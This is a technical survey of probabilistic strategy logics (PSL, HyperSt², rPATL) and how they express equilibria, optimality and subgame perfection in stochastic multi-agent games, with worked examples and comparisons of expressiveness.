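For two agents, let ui(x1, x2) be agent i's payoff when agent 1 follows x1 and agent 2 follows x2. In the original running example, u1(x1, x2) is Pβ(◇t1) and u2(x1, x2) is Pβ(◇t2), where β assigns x1 and x2 to the two agents. The formula for the existence of an equilibrium is

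∃x1 ∃x2 ( ∀y u1(y, x2) ≤ u1(x1, x2) ∧ ∀y u2(x1, y) ≤ u2(x1, x2) ).

The quantifier ∀y includes randomised strategies, but each agent's payoff in this game is linear in the probabilities it assigns to its two actions. No mixture does better than the better pure action, so we need only compare the payoff from the best pure deviation with the current payoff.

| Profile | First conjunct (agent 1) | Second conjunct (agent 2) |
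|---|---|---|
| (risk, help) | 0.8 ≤ 0.5, false | 0 ≤ 0, true |
| (risk, grab) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5, true | 0 ≤ 0, true |
| (pass, help) | 0.8 ≤ 0.8, true | 0.9 ≤ 0.8, false |
| (pass, grab) | 0.5 ≤ 0, false | 0.9 ≤ 0.9, true |

The first conjunct is false for (risk, help) but true for (risk, grab). Agent 1 earns 0.5 in both, so a fixed threshold on agent 1's payoff could not distinguish the two profiles. The formula also contains no payoffs, so it stays the same if the designer revises the odds of success.

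PSL can also describe equilibria with irrational probabilities, because its strategy variables range over all distributions, even though its constants are rational. Rajasekaran and Vardi point out that in some games every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. The SGL formula from the previous section is less flexible, because it needs the equilibrium payoffs as rational constants.

Different quantifiers in front of BR1 give other claims about agent 1. The formula ∃x1 ∀x2 BR1(x1, x2) means that agent 1 has a dominant strategy, which is false in the running example. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∀x2 ∃x1 BR1(x1, x2), which is true, but means only that agent 1 has a best response to each strategy of agent 2. For a maximin-optimal strategy one can write

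∃x1 ∀x2 ∀y1 ∃y2 u1(y1, y2) ≤ u1(x1, x2).

Whatever agent 1 earns with x1, agent 2 could hold agent 1 to no more than that if agent 1 used y1 instead. Risk satisfies this condition, with grab as y2. The formula presupposes that each strategy of agent 1 has a worst opposing strategy, which is true for memoryless strategies and reachability goals.

A binding can also change several agents' strategies at once. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* lists k-resilience, a form of stability against deviations by groups of up to k agents, among the concepts PSL can express. In the running example, (risk, grab) is not stable against a joint deviation, because both agents would gain by moving to (pass, help).

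### Selecting among equilibria

Adding ε to ui(β) on the right of the best-response inequality gives the condition for an ε-equilibrium. PSL can express this condition exactly for any rational ε, without a grid of thresholds.

To require payoffs within given bounds, one adds them to the equilibrium condition:

NE(β) ∧ ⋀ᵢ ( li ≤ ui(β) ∧ ui(β) ≤ ri ).

With an existential quantifier for each strategy variable, this is the constrained existence problem. The version with a shareholding partner shows why bounds are useful. It has two deterministic equilibria, (pass, help) with payoffs 0.8 and 1, and (risk, grab) with payoffs 0.5 and 0.125. Requiring both agents to earn at least 0.5 leaves only the first.

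A designer who does not know what bounds to set can ask for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, often called social welfare:

NE(β) ∧ ∀x1′ … ∀xn′ ( NE(β′) → Σᵢ ui(β′) ≤ Σᵢ ui(β) ),

where β′ binds the agents to x1′ to xn′. With the shareholding partner, (pass, help) wins by 1.8 to 0.625. The total does not have to be the criterion. Doubling all of one agent's rewards leaves the equilibria unchanged but can alter which of them has the highest total. Since PSL has multiplication, one could maximise the product of the payoffs instead, which favours equal divisions. Payoffs of 1 and 0.1 have a higher total than 0.5 and 0.5, but a lower product. Either version is false of every profile if infinitely many equilibria approach the best value without reaching it.

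The equilibrium (risk, grab) in this version also depends on a threat that is not credible. Agent 1 takes the risk because agent 2 plans to grab, but if agent 1 passed, agent 2 would do better to help. PSL can rule this out with a formula for subgame perfection, derived here from the semantics:

NE(β) ∧ ∀z1 … ∀zn Pγ( ◇¬NE(β) ) = 0,

where γ binds the agents to z1 to zn. The variables z1 to zn steer play to any history that the game allows, while β contains the profile under test. If that profile fails to be an equilibrium after some history, a suitable choice of z1 to zn reaches the history with positive probability and makes the formula false. For (risk, grab) it is enough to let z1 be pass, because the profile is not an equilibrium from s1. The inner condition judges goals afresh from the current state, so a game that continues after a success needs a label that records the success.

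### A system among rational agents

Designers often control only one participant, such as a server whose users have goals of their own. Rational synthesis is the problem of finding a strategy for that participant, here agent 1, which works when the others respond to their own incentives. If ψ is the property that the system should guarantee, *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* expresses the problem as

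∃x1 ∀x2 … ∀xn ( BR2(β) ∧ … ∧ BRn(β) → Pβ(ψ) = 1 ).

Agent 1 commits to x1, and ψ must then hold with probability 1 in every equilibrium among the remaining agents. Agent 1's strategy need not be a best response. A weaker version requires ψ to hold in at least one of those equilibria.

In the running example, agent 1 cannot secure ◇t1 with probability 1, but one can replace "= 1" with "≥ c" and look for the largest c that it can secure. When the partner holds shares, its only best response to pass is help, so agent 1 can secure 0.8 by passing. PATL would give 0.5 in the same game because it treats the partner as an adversary regardless of its incentives. Without the shares, the partner's best response to pass is grab, and agent 1 can secure only 0.5.

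If agent 1 can choose a strategy under which the other agents have no equilibrium, the left side of the implication is never true, so the whole formula is true for any ψ. This can happen with deterministic strategies if agents 2 and 3 play matching pennies, in which each shows one side of a coin and one agent wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. Adding the requirement that the other agents have at least one equilibrium once agent 1 has committed to x1 fixes this.

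### What PSL covers and what it leaves out

PSL contains both Strategy Logic and PATL. If the game's transitions and the players' strategies are deterministic, every probability is 0 or 1 and Pβ(ψ) = 1 means that ψ holds, so PSL is Strategy Logic in a different notation. The PATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥c(ψ) translates to a PSL formula with ∃ over the strategy variables of the agents in A, then ∀ over those of the other agents, followed by Pβ(ψ) ≥ c.

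PSL and SGL overlap roughly on the formulas that compare each probability with a constant. SGL describes goals with automata, while PSL uses LTL. Automata can express some goals that LTL alone cannot, such as p holding at every second step, but *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* argues that LTL is easier to read.

PSL has no rewards that accumulate along a path. A PSL payoff combines finitely many goals, each of which contributes a fixed amount once. This suits an agent that wants to reach a target, but not one that wants to use as little energy as possible on the way. For a fixed number of steps, PSL can work around this, because the expected number of visits to p-states in steps 0 to K is the sum of the probabilities P(Xᵏ p) for k from 0 to K, where Xᵏ stands for k copies of X. This sum has K + 1 terms, so no finite sum of this kind covers a task of unlimited length.

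In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) instead added an operator for one kind of equilibrium to a logic that already had accumulated rewards. PSL has no such operator, but its users can define the equilibrium they want.

### The vanilla fragment

Because PSL's model-checking problem is undecidable for strategies with unlimited memory, its practical use depends on restrictions. One restriction concerns the strategies and another concerns the formulas. In the vanilla fragment, each temporal operator sits directly under a probability term. The path formulas are only

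φ, X φ and φ U φ,

where each φ is a history formula. Reachability goals qualify, because ◇t1 abbreviates "true U t1". Safety goals do too, since the probability of never crashing is 1 minus the probability of ◇crash. The goal □(request → ◇grant) does not, because it has one temporal operator inside another with no probability term between them. If the goal must hold with probability 1, one can require instead that play almost surely never reaches a request from which ◇grant has a probability below 1. This version is vanilla, but it nests one probability term inside another.

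Nesting depth is the largest number of probability terms that lie one inside another. For memoryless strategies, it strongly affects the known bounds on the complexity of checking a vanilla formula. In the equilibrium formula for the running example, the terms for the old and new payoffs are not nested, and each contains only ◇t1 or ◇t2, so the formula has depth 1. Sums, conjunctions and strategy quantifiers do not increase the depth, so the formulas for ε-equilibrium, payoff bounds, social welfare and rational synthesis also have depth 1 if the goals are this simple. The formula for subgame perfection has depth 2 because it puts a whole equilibrium condition inside a probability term.

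*Probabilistic Strategy Logic* counts all its examples as vanilla for simple goals, but one needs an adjustment. It expresses that two events are independent by

Pβ(ψ1 ∧ ψ2) = Pβ(ψ1) × Pβ(ψ2).

When ψ1 = ◇t1 and ψ2 = ◇t2, the conjunction comes between the probability term and the temporal operators, which the vanilla grammar does not allow. In the running example, one can write ◇(t1 ∧ t2) instead, because both agents succeed only by reaching the same state. Under (pass, help), the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.64, so the two successes are not independent.

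### Restricting strategies and adding private information

Later work has mostly kept the best-response formula and changed either the strategies it quantifies over or the payoffs it compares. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* already makes two changes to the strategies. First, it includes variables that range only over deterministic strategies, which makes it possible to ask for a deterministic equilibrium and still test it against randomised deviations. Second, it allows partial observation, under which an agent must behave identically in states it cannot tell apart. A deviation then counts only if the agent has the information to carry it out, so a profile can be an equilibrium because an agent cannot see when deviating would benefit it.

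*Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) adds a quantifier for natural strategies to PSL. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action or a distribution over actions, and the agent follows the first rule that applies. For example, a voter might scan the ballot if it is not yet scanned, otherwise enter a vote if none is recorded, and otherwise do nothing. The complexity of a strategy is the total length of its conditions, and the new quantifier means "there is a natural strategy of complexity k". Berthon and colleagues use the quantifier to translate a coalition logic into PSL. They do not use it to study equilibria, but placing it in front of the equilibrium condition could express that there is a profile of simple strategies from which no agent gains by deviating, even to a complicated strategy.

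Changing the payoffs has led further in expressing equilibria. Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms*, applied PSL to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules, such as those of an auction, for people with private interests. Each agent has a type, for example the value that a bidder places on the item for sale, and the agents know only the probabilities of each other's types. Mittelmann and colleagues give each agent a separate strategy variable for each of its types and define three payoff terms:

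- the *ex post* payoff, for one fixed combination of everybody's types;
- the *interim* payoff, which averages over the other agents' types, given the agent's own;
- the *ex ante* payoff, which averages over all types, including the agent's own.

A Bayesian-Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no agent of any type can raise its interim payoff by switching strategies. The formula for Nash equilibrium uses ex post payoffs and is more demanding, since each strategy must be a best response for every combination of types.

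The running example shows the difference if the partner holds shares with probability r and agent 1 cannot find out whether it does. In one profile, agent 1 passes, a partner with shares helps, and a partner without shares grabs. Passing earns agent 1 an interim payoff of 0.8r and taking the risk earns 0.5, so the profile is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium exactly when r ≥ 0.625. The profile never satisfies the ex post formula, because agent 1 would rather take the risk if it knew that the partner had no shares.

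A designer can use these formulas to ask whether a mechanism has an equilibrium that produces a desired distribution of outcomes. Other equilibria may produce different distributions, so a cautious designer would want the stronger formula that covers every equilibrium. Mittelmann and colleagues also express whether agents expect to gain by taking part. In one of their examples, truthful reporting is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, but the mechanism does not guarantee every agent a non-negative interim payoff. These examples demonstrate what PSL can express. For an auction in which bidders either buy at a fixed price or take a chance on a random draw among the highest bidders, they take the equilibrium from earlier economic work. The formulas can become long, since n agents with m types each have mⁿ combinations of types.

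*Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2024) lets formulas measure how much an agent can learn from what it observes. It defines the degree of observability of an event as the probability that an agent can be certain the event happened, given that it did. In the paper's example, agent 2 tries to copy a message that agent 1 sends. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.1 it both succeeds and triggers a warning that agent 1 can see, so the degree of observability is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

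Mu and colleagues give no new equilibrium formula, but their term for the degree of observability can replace the payoff in the existing one. A thief who wants to stay unnoticed plays a best response if no other strategy makes theft less observable. If the thief deviates to a strategy of never stealing, the degree of observability involves division by zero and has no value. PSL's convention makes the inequality for that deviation false, so no strategy of the thief counts as a best response. The formula therefore has to restrict the comparison to deviations under which theft has positive probability.

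## Comparing two plays of one game in HyperSt²

PSL tests a best response by giving two probability terms different bindings. The logic HyperSt² makes a similar comparison between two plays of the same game. The idea comes from computer security, where many requirements, called hyperproperties, concern several runs of a system at once. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) gives three examples: one run reaches a goal faster than all others, two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, and similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Checking any of these requires looking at more than one run. Optimality is also a hyperproperty, since it depends on what would have happened under a different strategy.

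Gerlach and colleagues introduced HyperSt² in 2025 for turn-based stochastic games. It combines HyperPCTL's comparison of probabilities across runs with SGL's strategy quantifiers, which can appear deep inside a formula.

### State variables and strategy quantifiers

A HyperSt² formula begins by quantifying over states. Each state variable, here v or w, marks the start of one play, which this section also calls v or w. Strategy quantifiers then attach strategies to the plays:

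- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_v means that the agents in A have strategies for play v such that the rest of the formula is true.
- ‖A‖_v means that the rest is true for all strategies of the agents in A in play v.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_v,w and ‖A‖_v,w do the same, but attach the same strategies to both plays.

A later quantifier replaces the strategies of the agents it names in the plays it names, and keeps all other strategies. Atomic propositions also have an index, so t1_v is true if play v is currently in a t1 state. The formula v = w is true if plays v and w are currently in the same state.

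Probability terms have the form P(X φ) or P(φ U φ), as in vanilla PSL, and formulas can add, subtract, multiply and compare them. A formula can use these terms only after quantifiers have assigned every agent a strategy in every play. In ATL, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ already includes "whatever the others do", while HyperSt² requires an explicit ‖2‖. This makes formulas longer, but a restriction to memoryless strategies, for example, then applies to the adversaries as well, unlike in SGL.

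Once every agent has a strategy in every play, each play is a Markov chain of its own. HyperSt² evaluates probabilities on the product of these chains. For two plays, the states of the product are pairs, and the probability of moving from (x, y) to (x′, y′) is

P_v(x, x′) · P_w(y, y′),

where P_v and P_w are the transition probabilities of the two chains. The plays therefore advance in step, but chance affects each of them independently. If a probability term mentions only one play, its value is the same as in that play's own chain.

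The product matters when one term mentions both plays. Suppose agent 1 takes the risk in play v of the running example, while the agents use (pass, help) in play w. The term P(¬t1_w U t1_v) is the probability that play v reaches t1 no later than play w does. It equals 0.5, the probability that the risk succeeds, because a successful risk reaches t1 in one step and help needs two. Play w reaches t1 first with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and neither play reaches it with probability 0.1. A PSL probability term has only one binding, so it cannot directly compare when two plays reach t1. PSL can add up products of probabilities, one for each possible arrival time, but no finite sum covers every case when the arrival time is unbounded.

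### The optimality formula states dominance

For a game with a single initial state, labelled init, Gerlach and colleagues express that agent 1 has an optimal strategy for reaching t1 by

∀v ∀w ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_v ‖1‖_w ‖2‖_v,w ( init_v ∧ init_w → P(◇t1_v) ≥ P(◇t1_w) ).

- ∀v ∀w, together with the condition on init, makes both plays start in the initial state. For any other pair of states the implication is trivially true.
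- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_v picks the strategy σ of agent 1 that is supposed to be optimal, and uses it in play v.
- ‖1‖_w lets agent 1 use any alternative σ′ in play w.
- ‖2‖_v,w lets agent 2 use any strategy τ, but the same one in both plays.

The final comparison is then u1(σ, τ) ≥ u1(σ′, τ). By definition, σ is a dominant strategy if this holds for every σ′ and every τ.

The formula is false in the running example because agent 1 has no dominant strategy. Pass is the only best response to help, and risk is the only best response to grab. Yet risk is maximin-optimal for agent 1, so a designer who meant maximin optimality would wrongly conclude that agent 1 has no optimal strategy. The corresponding formula for agent 2 is true because grab is its dominant strategy.

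The shared index on ‖2‖ is essential. If agent 2 could use different strategies in the two plays, written ‖2‖_v ‖2‖_w, the formula would compare agent 1's worst result under σ to the best result agent 1 could get with any strategy against the most favourable opponent. In the running example, σ would have to guarantee 0.8. Hardly any strategy in a real game would meet this standard.

### A maximin version

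A formula for maximin-optimality needs only a different quantifier for agent 2. The following version is a derivation from the semantics and does not appear in the paper:

∀v ∀w ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_v ‖1‖_w ‖2‖_v ⟨⟨2⟩⟩_w ( init_v ∧ init_w → P(◇t1_v) ≥ P(◇t1_w) ).

Agent 2 now has a separate strategy in each play. It may use any strategy τ against σ in play v, but in play w it must have a reply τ′ to σ′ that gives agent 1 no more than agent 1 earned in play v. In symbols, for all σ′ and τ there is a τ′ such that u1(σ′, τ′) ≤ u1(σ, τ).

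As with PSL's maximin formula, risk satisfies this condition in the running example, because agent 2 can grab in play w. Pass does not, because agent 2 can grab in play v, and then no strategy of agent 2 in play w holds agent 1 to 0 if agent 1 plays risk there.

Any σ that satisfies the condition is maximin-optimal, since no alternative has a higher worst case. The converse could fail if, under some σ′, agent 2 can push agent 1's payoff arbitrarily close to the value but not down to it. In that case, there might be no τ′ that is good enough. This doesn't happen in finite turn-based games with two agents and reachability or safety goals, because agent 2 has a single memoryless deterministic strategy that keeps agent 1's payoff at or below the value whatever agent 1 does. This strategy can always serve as τ′.

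In one concurrent game, agent 2 hides behind a hill and wants to get home, while agent 1 has one snowball and wants to stop agent 2. In each round, agent 1 throws or waits, and agent 2 simultaneously runs or stays hidden. Agent 2 succeeds if it runs while agent 1 waits, and fails if it runs while agent 1 throws. If agent 1 throws while agent 2 is hidden, the snowball is gone and agent 2 walks home.

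If agent 1 throws with probability 1/2 in each round, agent 2 can stay hidden until the throw and get home with probability 1, so agent 1's payoff is 0. Agent 1 can instead remember the round number n and throw with probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. If agent 2 then never runs, there is a positive probability that the throw never comes. If agent 2 runs in some round, it risks a throw in that round. Agent 1 therefore always has a positive chance of success, but agent 2 can make that chance as small as it likes by running late enough. The value is 0, so both strategies are maximin-optimal, but the first fails the condition when the second is σ′.

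The claim that *some* optimal strategy exists is correct even then. If an optimal strategy has no worst opponent, all its payoffs lie strictly above the value, so it satisfies the condition. If every optimal strategy has a worst opponent, they all satisfy it. The same reasoning applies to the maximin formula in PSL, so its proviso that each strategy of agent 1 has a worst opponent matters for testing a particular strategy, but not for deciding whether an optimal one exists.

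### The equilibrium formula

For two agents with goals ◇t1 and ◇t2, Gerlach and colleagues express the existence of a Nash equilibrium by

∀v ∀w ( init_v ∧ init_w → ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩_v,w ( ‖1‖_w P(◇t1_v) ≥ P(◇t1_w) ∧ ‖2‖_w P(◇t2_v) ≥ P(◇t2_w) ) ).

The quantifier ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩_v,w assigns the same strategy profile to plays v and w. Play v keeps this profile throughout. In the first conjunct, ‖1‖_w replaces agent 1's strategy in play w but leaves agent 2's unchanged, so w is the play that would result if agent 1 alone deviated. This replacement applies only within the first conjunct, so agent 1 has its original strategy in play w again when ‖2‖_w replaces agent 2's.

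Each conjunct has to compare the same agent's goal in both plays. If the first conjunct had t2 instead of t1 on its right side, it would compare agent 1's success with agent 2's. The formula would then be false for (risk, grab), the only deterministic equilibrium of the running example, because agent 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 in play v, while agent 2 succeeds with probability 0.9 in play w if agent 1 passes. With the right indices, the formula is true for (risk, grab) and false for the other three deterministic profiles.

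Two plays are enough for any number of agents, because each new conjunct can reuse play w for another agent's deviation. Subtracting ε from the right side of each comparison gives the condition for an ε-equilibrium. Comparing two equilibria, for example to state that one has a higher total payoff than any other, requires a third play for the other equilibrium's profile.

### States before strategies

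HyperSt² quantifies over states before strategies, so the choice of strategy can depend on where the plays start. HyperPCTL for Markov decision processes quantifies over strategies first, so the same strategy has to work for every starting state.

Consider a courier that starts at depot a or depot b. Both roads lead to the same junction, where the courier turns towards x or y. A parcel from a has to go to x and one from b has to go to y. Take the formula

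∀v ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_v ( (a_v → P(◇x_v) = 1) ∧ (b_v → P(◇y_v) = 1) ).

The formula is true over memoryless strategies, since each depot has a suitable one. But no single memoryless strategy suits both depots, because the courier has to make the same choice at the junction wherever it came from. The formula would therefore be false if the strategy quantifier came first.

With unlimited memory, the order makes no difference for one play and one strategy. Gerlach and colleagues show that the strategies for the different starting states can be merged into one that records where the play started and acts accordingly. With several plays, the order matters even with unlimited memory. Suppose the courier in play v has to go to x if play w started at a, and to y if play w started at b. HyperSt² allows the strategy for play v to be chosen after both starting states are known. A strategy chosen beforehand cannot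 meet this requirement, since it depends only on what happens in its own play.

A designer who wants one memoryless strategy for both depots can still ask for it in HyperSt² by starting a play at each and sharing the strategy:

∀v ∀w ( a_v ∧ b_w → ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_v,w ( P(◇x_v) = 1 ∧ P(◇y_w) = 1 ) ).

This is false over memoryless strategies, as it should be. The method needs a label and one play for each starting state, so the formula depends on the size of the game.

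The order also affects attempts to express subgame perfection. Replacing init_v ∧ init_w with v = w in the equilibrium formula requires an equilibrium from every state but allows a different profile for each starting state. An example is the game where two players can sign a document one after the other, with the added requirement that the players earn nothing if play starts with the first signer. The formula is true in this game because it can use one profile from the first signer's state, where neither player signs, and another from the second signer's state, where the second player signs. But in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium both players sign.

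Merging the two profiles into one with memory does not solve the problem. The second player can use its memory to sign when play begins at its own state and refuse when play arrives there from the first signer. The merged profile is then an equilibrium from each starting state but still relies on a threat that is not credible.

### Continued and restarted strategies

When one probability term contains another, SGL restarts the agents' strategies, while HyperSt² lets them continue. Gerlach and colleagues show the difference with the agent that can stay in a state labelled p or move to one labelled q, and the formula

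⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P( X ( p ∧ P(X q) = 1 ) ) = 1,

in which the agent should be in a p-state after one step and in a q-state after two. The natural strategy has two modes: stay in the first mode, then switch to the second mode and move.

SGL puts the strategy back into its first mode for the inner term, so the agent stays again and the formula is false.

HyperSt² replaces the strategy's initial mode with the mode the automaton has reached at that point of the play. The inner probability term therefore starts in the second mode, the agent moves, and the formula is true. Memoryless strategies have no mode to carry over, so with them the formula is false in both logics. Inserting a second ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ in front of the inner term makes it true in both, because the agent can then choose again. But the changed formula lets the agent change its plan, so it no longer requires one plan to cover both steps.

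Neither treatment of memory seems to reduce to the other, so Gerlach and colleagues conjecture that HyperSt² does not contain SGL, even if SGL uses temporal operators instead of automata and quantifies explicitly over every agent's strategy. HyperSt² clearly does not contain SGL with automata, because automata can describe goals that the temporal operators of HyperSt² cannot.

PSL also lets strategies continue. According to *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, it does this by keeping the entire history of play and leaving the strategies unchanged. PSL can therefore test a strategy profile after a history that the profile would never produce, which its formula for subgame perfection requires. HyperSt² has no obvious way to do this, because a strategy's mode depends only on the play to which a quantifier attached it.

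Continued strategies are useful for fallback plans. In another example from Gerlach and colleagues, for games without chance, two agents cooperate to reach r, and agent 1 would settle for t if agent 2 broke the agreement. The formula contains

P(◇r_v) = 1 ∧ ‖2‖_w P( □( ¬(v = w) → ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_w P(◇t_w) = 1 ) ) = 1.

Both plays start with the agreed profile, and ‖2‖_w lets agent 2 deviate from it in play w. As long as agent 2 follows the profile, the plays visit the same states. Once the plays differ, agent 1 must be able to switch to a strategy that reaches t.

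The inner part of this formula has no quantifier for agent 2, so agent 2 keeps its deviating strategy there, and agent 1 can choose its fallback knowing that strategy. Adding ‖2‖_w after ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_w would require the fallback to work against any strategy agent 2 might switch to. In a game with chance, the test v = w would not reliably detect a breach, because two plays with identical strategies can diverge randomly.

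### Relation to other hyperlogics

There are several other logics for hyperproperties, some for systems with chance and others for games without it. Gerlach and colleagues prove that HyperSt² has an equivalent for every formula in some of these logics, but only conjecture how it relates to the rest.

| Logic | Setting of the comparison | Relation to HyperSt² | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperPCTL without time bounds | Markov chains | HyperSt² contains it | proved |
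| HyperSL, if each strategy variable belongs to one agent | turn-based games without chance | HyperSt² contains it | proved |
| HyperATL* | turn-based games without chance | HyperSt² contains it | follows from the result on HyperSL |
| HyperPCTL | Markov decision processes | neither contains the other | conjecture |
| PHL | Markov decision processes | neither contains the other | conjecture |
| HyperPCTL* | Markov decision processes | neither contains the other | conjecture |

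The result on Markov chains is simple because they involve no choices. The translation adds a single agent without real choices, quantifies over its strategies in every play, and leaves the rest of the HyperPCTL formula unchanged. For Markov decision processes, the order of quantifiers prevents the same result, since HyperSt² quantifies over states before strategies. According to Gerlach and colleagues, HyperSt² would strictly contain HyperPCTL there too, apart from time bounds, if it quantified over strategies first. They chose the current order and a more flexible use of strategy quantifiers, which they consider more suitable for games.

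PHL is a logic for Markov decision processes that compares the probabilities of LTL goals under different strategies. Unlike HyperSt², it allows temporal operators directly inside one another, but it does not allow one probability term inside another, as HyperSt² does. HyperPCTL*, originally defined only for Markov chains, can start a new random run in the middle of a formula while keeping an earlier run fixed. In HyperSt², all plays start at the beginning of the formula, and every probability term draws their futures afresh. These differences make the conjectures plausible but do not prove them, since one logic may be able to express indirectly what another expresses directly.

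HyperSL, which Beutner and Finkbeiner study, extends Strategy Logic with variables for plays, so it can compare two plays moment by moment, which ordinary Strategy Logic cannot do. One of their formulas describes an equilibrium in which no agent could reach its goal sooner by deviating. In the version of the running example where every gamble succeeds, (pass, help) meets Strategy Logic's equilibrium condition because both agents reach their goals. It doesn't meet the HyperSL condition, because agent 1 reaches t1 after two steps and could have reached it after one by taking the risk.

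HyperATL* also compares plays, but it refers to strategies only through what coalitions can enforce. Beutner and Finkbeiner say that it does not support the explicit reasoning about strategies needed to express the existence of a Nash equilibrium. The result for HyperSL carries over to HyperATL* on turn-based games because HyperATL* can be translated into HyperSL without making agents share a strategy variable.

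A HyperSL formula can start a new play from the current state of an old one. The translation into HyperSt² instead starts all plays at the beginning. A play introduced later in the formula follows the same strategies as the old one until that point, then switches to its own. This works because Gerlach and colleagues restrict the result to deterministic strategies in games without chance, where two plays with the same strategies pass through the same states. With chance, the two plays could reach different states before the switch, so the construction would not work.

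HyperSt² can also translate some uses of the built-in equilibrium operator of rPATL, an extension of PATL.

### Scope compared with PSL, and later work

Gerlach and colleagues describe HyperSt² as, to their knowledge, the first hyperlogic for stochastic games. Their survey of related logics does not discuss PSL, which could already compare an agent's payoffs under different strategy profiles six years earlier. The two logics express the two central formulas about equally well. If each agent in each play gets its own PSL strategy variable, except where HyperSt² shares a strategy and the variable is shared too, the optimality formula becomes PSL's formula for dominance. The equilibrium formula translates in the same way.

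Unlike PSL, HyperSt² can quantify over starting states and describe events that involve two plays at once. PSL has other features that HyperSt² lacks: it allows arbitrary LTL goals and division, and it can bind one strategy variable to several agents. Division matters least, because a designer can rewrite "the probability of t1 given t2 is at least 0.5" as P(◇(t1_v ∧ t2_v)) ≥ 0.5 · P(◇t2_v) and require that P(◇t2_v) > 0. This translation works in the running example because the agents can both succeed only in the same state.

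The largest difference is that PSL covers concurrent games, while HyperSt² is limited to turn-based ones. Letting the agents in a concurrent game move one after the other would change the game, because the second agent would see the first agent's move. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the first agent's guaranteed probability of winning would fall from 1/2 to 0. A translation would have to hide the first move, but agents in HyperSt² observe every state.

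Like PSL, HyperSt² has no rewards that accumulate along a play. Gerlach and colleagues name expected rewards and concurrent games as future work.

Two related papers from 2026 deal with systems that have at most one agent. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) look for comparisons of probabilities that an algorithm can check efficiently in a Markov decision process. They exclude events that involve two plays at once, so once the strategies are fixed, one can compute each probability separately on the original model, without building a product.

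The first example is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one, which flips the coin twice, uses the first result if the two differ, and otherwise tries again. In this version, an adversary can change the bias before every flip, within the range from 0.59 to 0.61. The checker finds that the two outcomes need not be equally likely, but that their probabilities never differ by more than 0.1. By direct calculation, the largest possible difference is about 0.04. The claim covers all strategies of the adversary, including those with memory and randomisation, but the example has no second agent to respond to the adversary.

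*Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Carelli and Finkbeiner, 2026) adds probabilities that are conditional on a sequence of observations, which may be infinite. One of its formulas means that, with probability greater than 0.1, the environment behaves in such a way that the system fails with probability greater than 0.4. An infinite sequence of observations usually has probability 0, so the ordinary definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. The paper instead uses disintegration, a more general definition from measure theory that gives a conditional distribution for almost every sequence. The logic has no strategy quantifiers, and its model checking applies to Markov chains. A designer could use it to analyse a fixed finite-memory profile, but not to ask whether an agent would gain by deviating from that profile.

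## Built-in equilibrium operators and the PRISM-games model checker

PSL and HyperSt² use quantifiers and comparisons to express that a profile is an equilibrium. A logic can instead have a single operator for this, which lets a model checker use an algorithm designed for that operator. Kwiatkowska and colleagues took this approach in 2018 with rPATL, which extends PATL with rewards that accumulate along a play, such as time taken or energy used. They implemented it in PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, and published a fuller account of the logic and its algorithms in 2020.

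### The operator

For two coalitions C and C′ that together contain every agent, the new formula is

⟨⟨C : C′⟩⟩max≥x ( P[ψ1] + P[ψ2] ).

Here ψ1 is the goal of C and ψ2 is the goal of C′, each with a single temporal operator, as in vanilla PSL. The formula is true in a state if there is a strategy profile with three properties:

- it is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium between the two coalitions;
- no other such equilibrium has a higher total payoff;
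- its total payoff is at least x.

The designer fixes ε beforehand, and it does not appear in the formula. Other comparisons can replace ≥, and "max=?" returns the total itself. Two expected rewards can replace the two probabilities, and a "min" version selects the equilibrium with the lowest total. For example, a designer can ask how many steps two robots need in total to reach their goals if each minimises its own number of steps. PSL and HyperSt² cannot express this directly because they have no accumulated rewards.

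The operator bounds only the total. A total of at least 1 could mean that both coalitions succeed with probability 0.5, or that one always succeeds and the other never does. But a total of 2 requires both probabilities to be 1.

In the running example, consider

⟨⟨1 : 2⟩⟩max≥1.6 ( P[F t1] + P[F t2] ),

where F is rPATL's notation for ◇. With ε = 0.1 this is true. The profile (pass, help) is a 0.1-equilibrium from s1 as well as from s0, and no other profile exceeds its total of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

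The answer is sensitive to ε. With ε = 0, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is (risk, grab), with a total of 0.5. With ε = 0.05, the best total is 0.875, which the agents reach if each picks either action with probability 0.5. In the 2018 semantics, ε applies only to goals without a time limit. Every play from s0 is decided within two steps, so adding "within two steps" to both goals changes no payoff. But it lowers the best total for ε = 0.1 from 1.6 to 0.5.

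### The algorithm

The model checker works through a formula from the inside out and computes the set of states that satisfy each part.

1. It merges each coalition into one player, whose actions are the combinations of its members' actions.
2. With no steps left to play, a player's value in a state is 1 if the state satisfies its goal and 0 otherwise.
3. For each additional step, it visits every state. If one player has already succeeded or can no longer succeed, it assumes that both players now maximise the other's chances. This is an ordinary Markov decision process.
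4. In any other state, it sets up a matrix game in which the players choose actions a and b at the same time. Player i's payoff is Σ_s′ P(s, (a, b), s′) · vᵢ(s′), where vᵢ(s′) is that player's value in s′ with one step fewer to play.
5. It finds all Nash equilibria of the matrix game and keeps one with the highest total. The payoffs of that equilibrium become the new values of the state.

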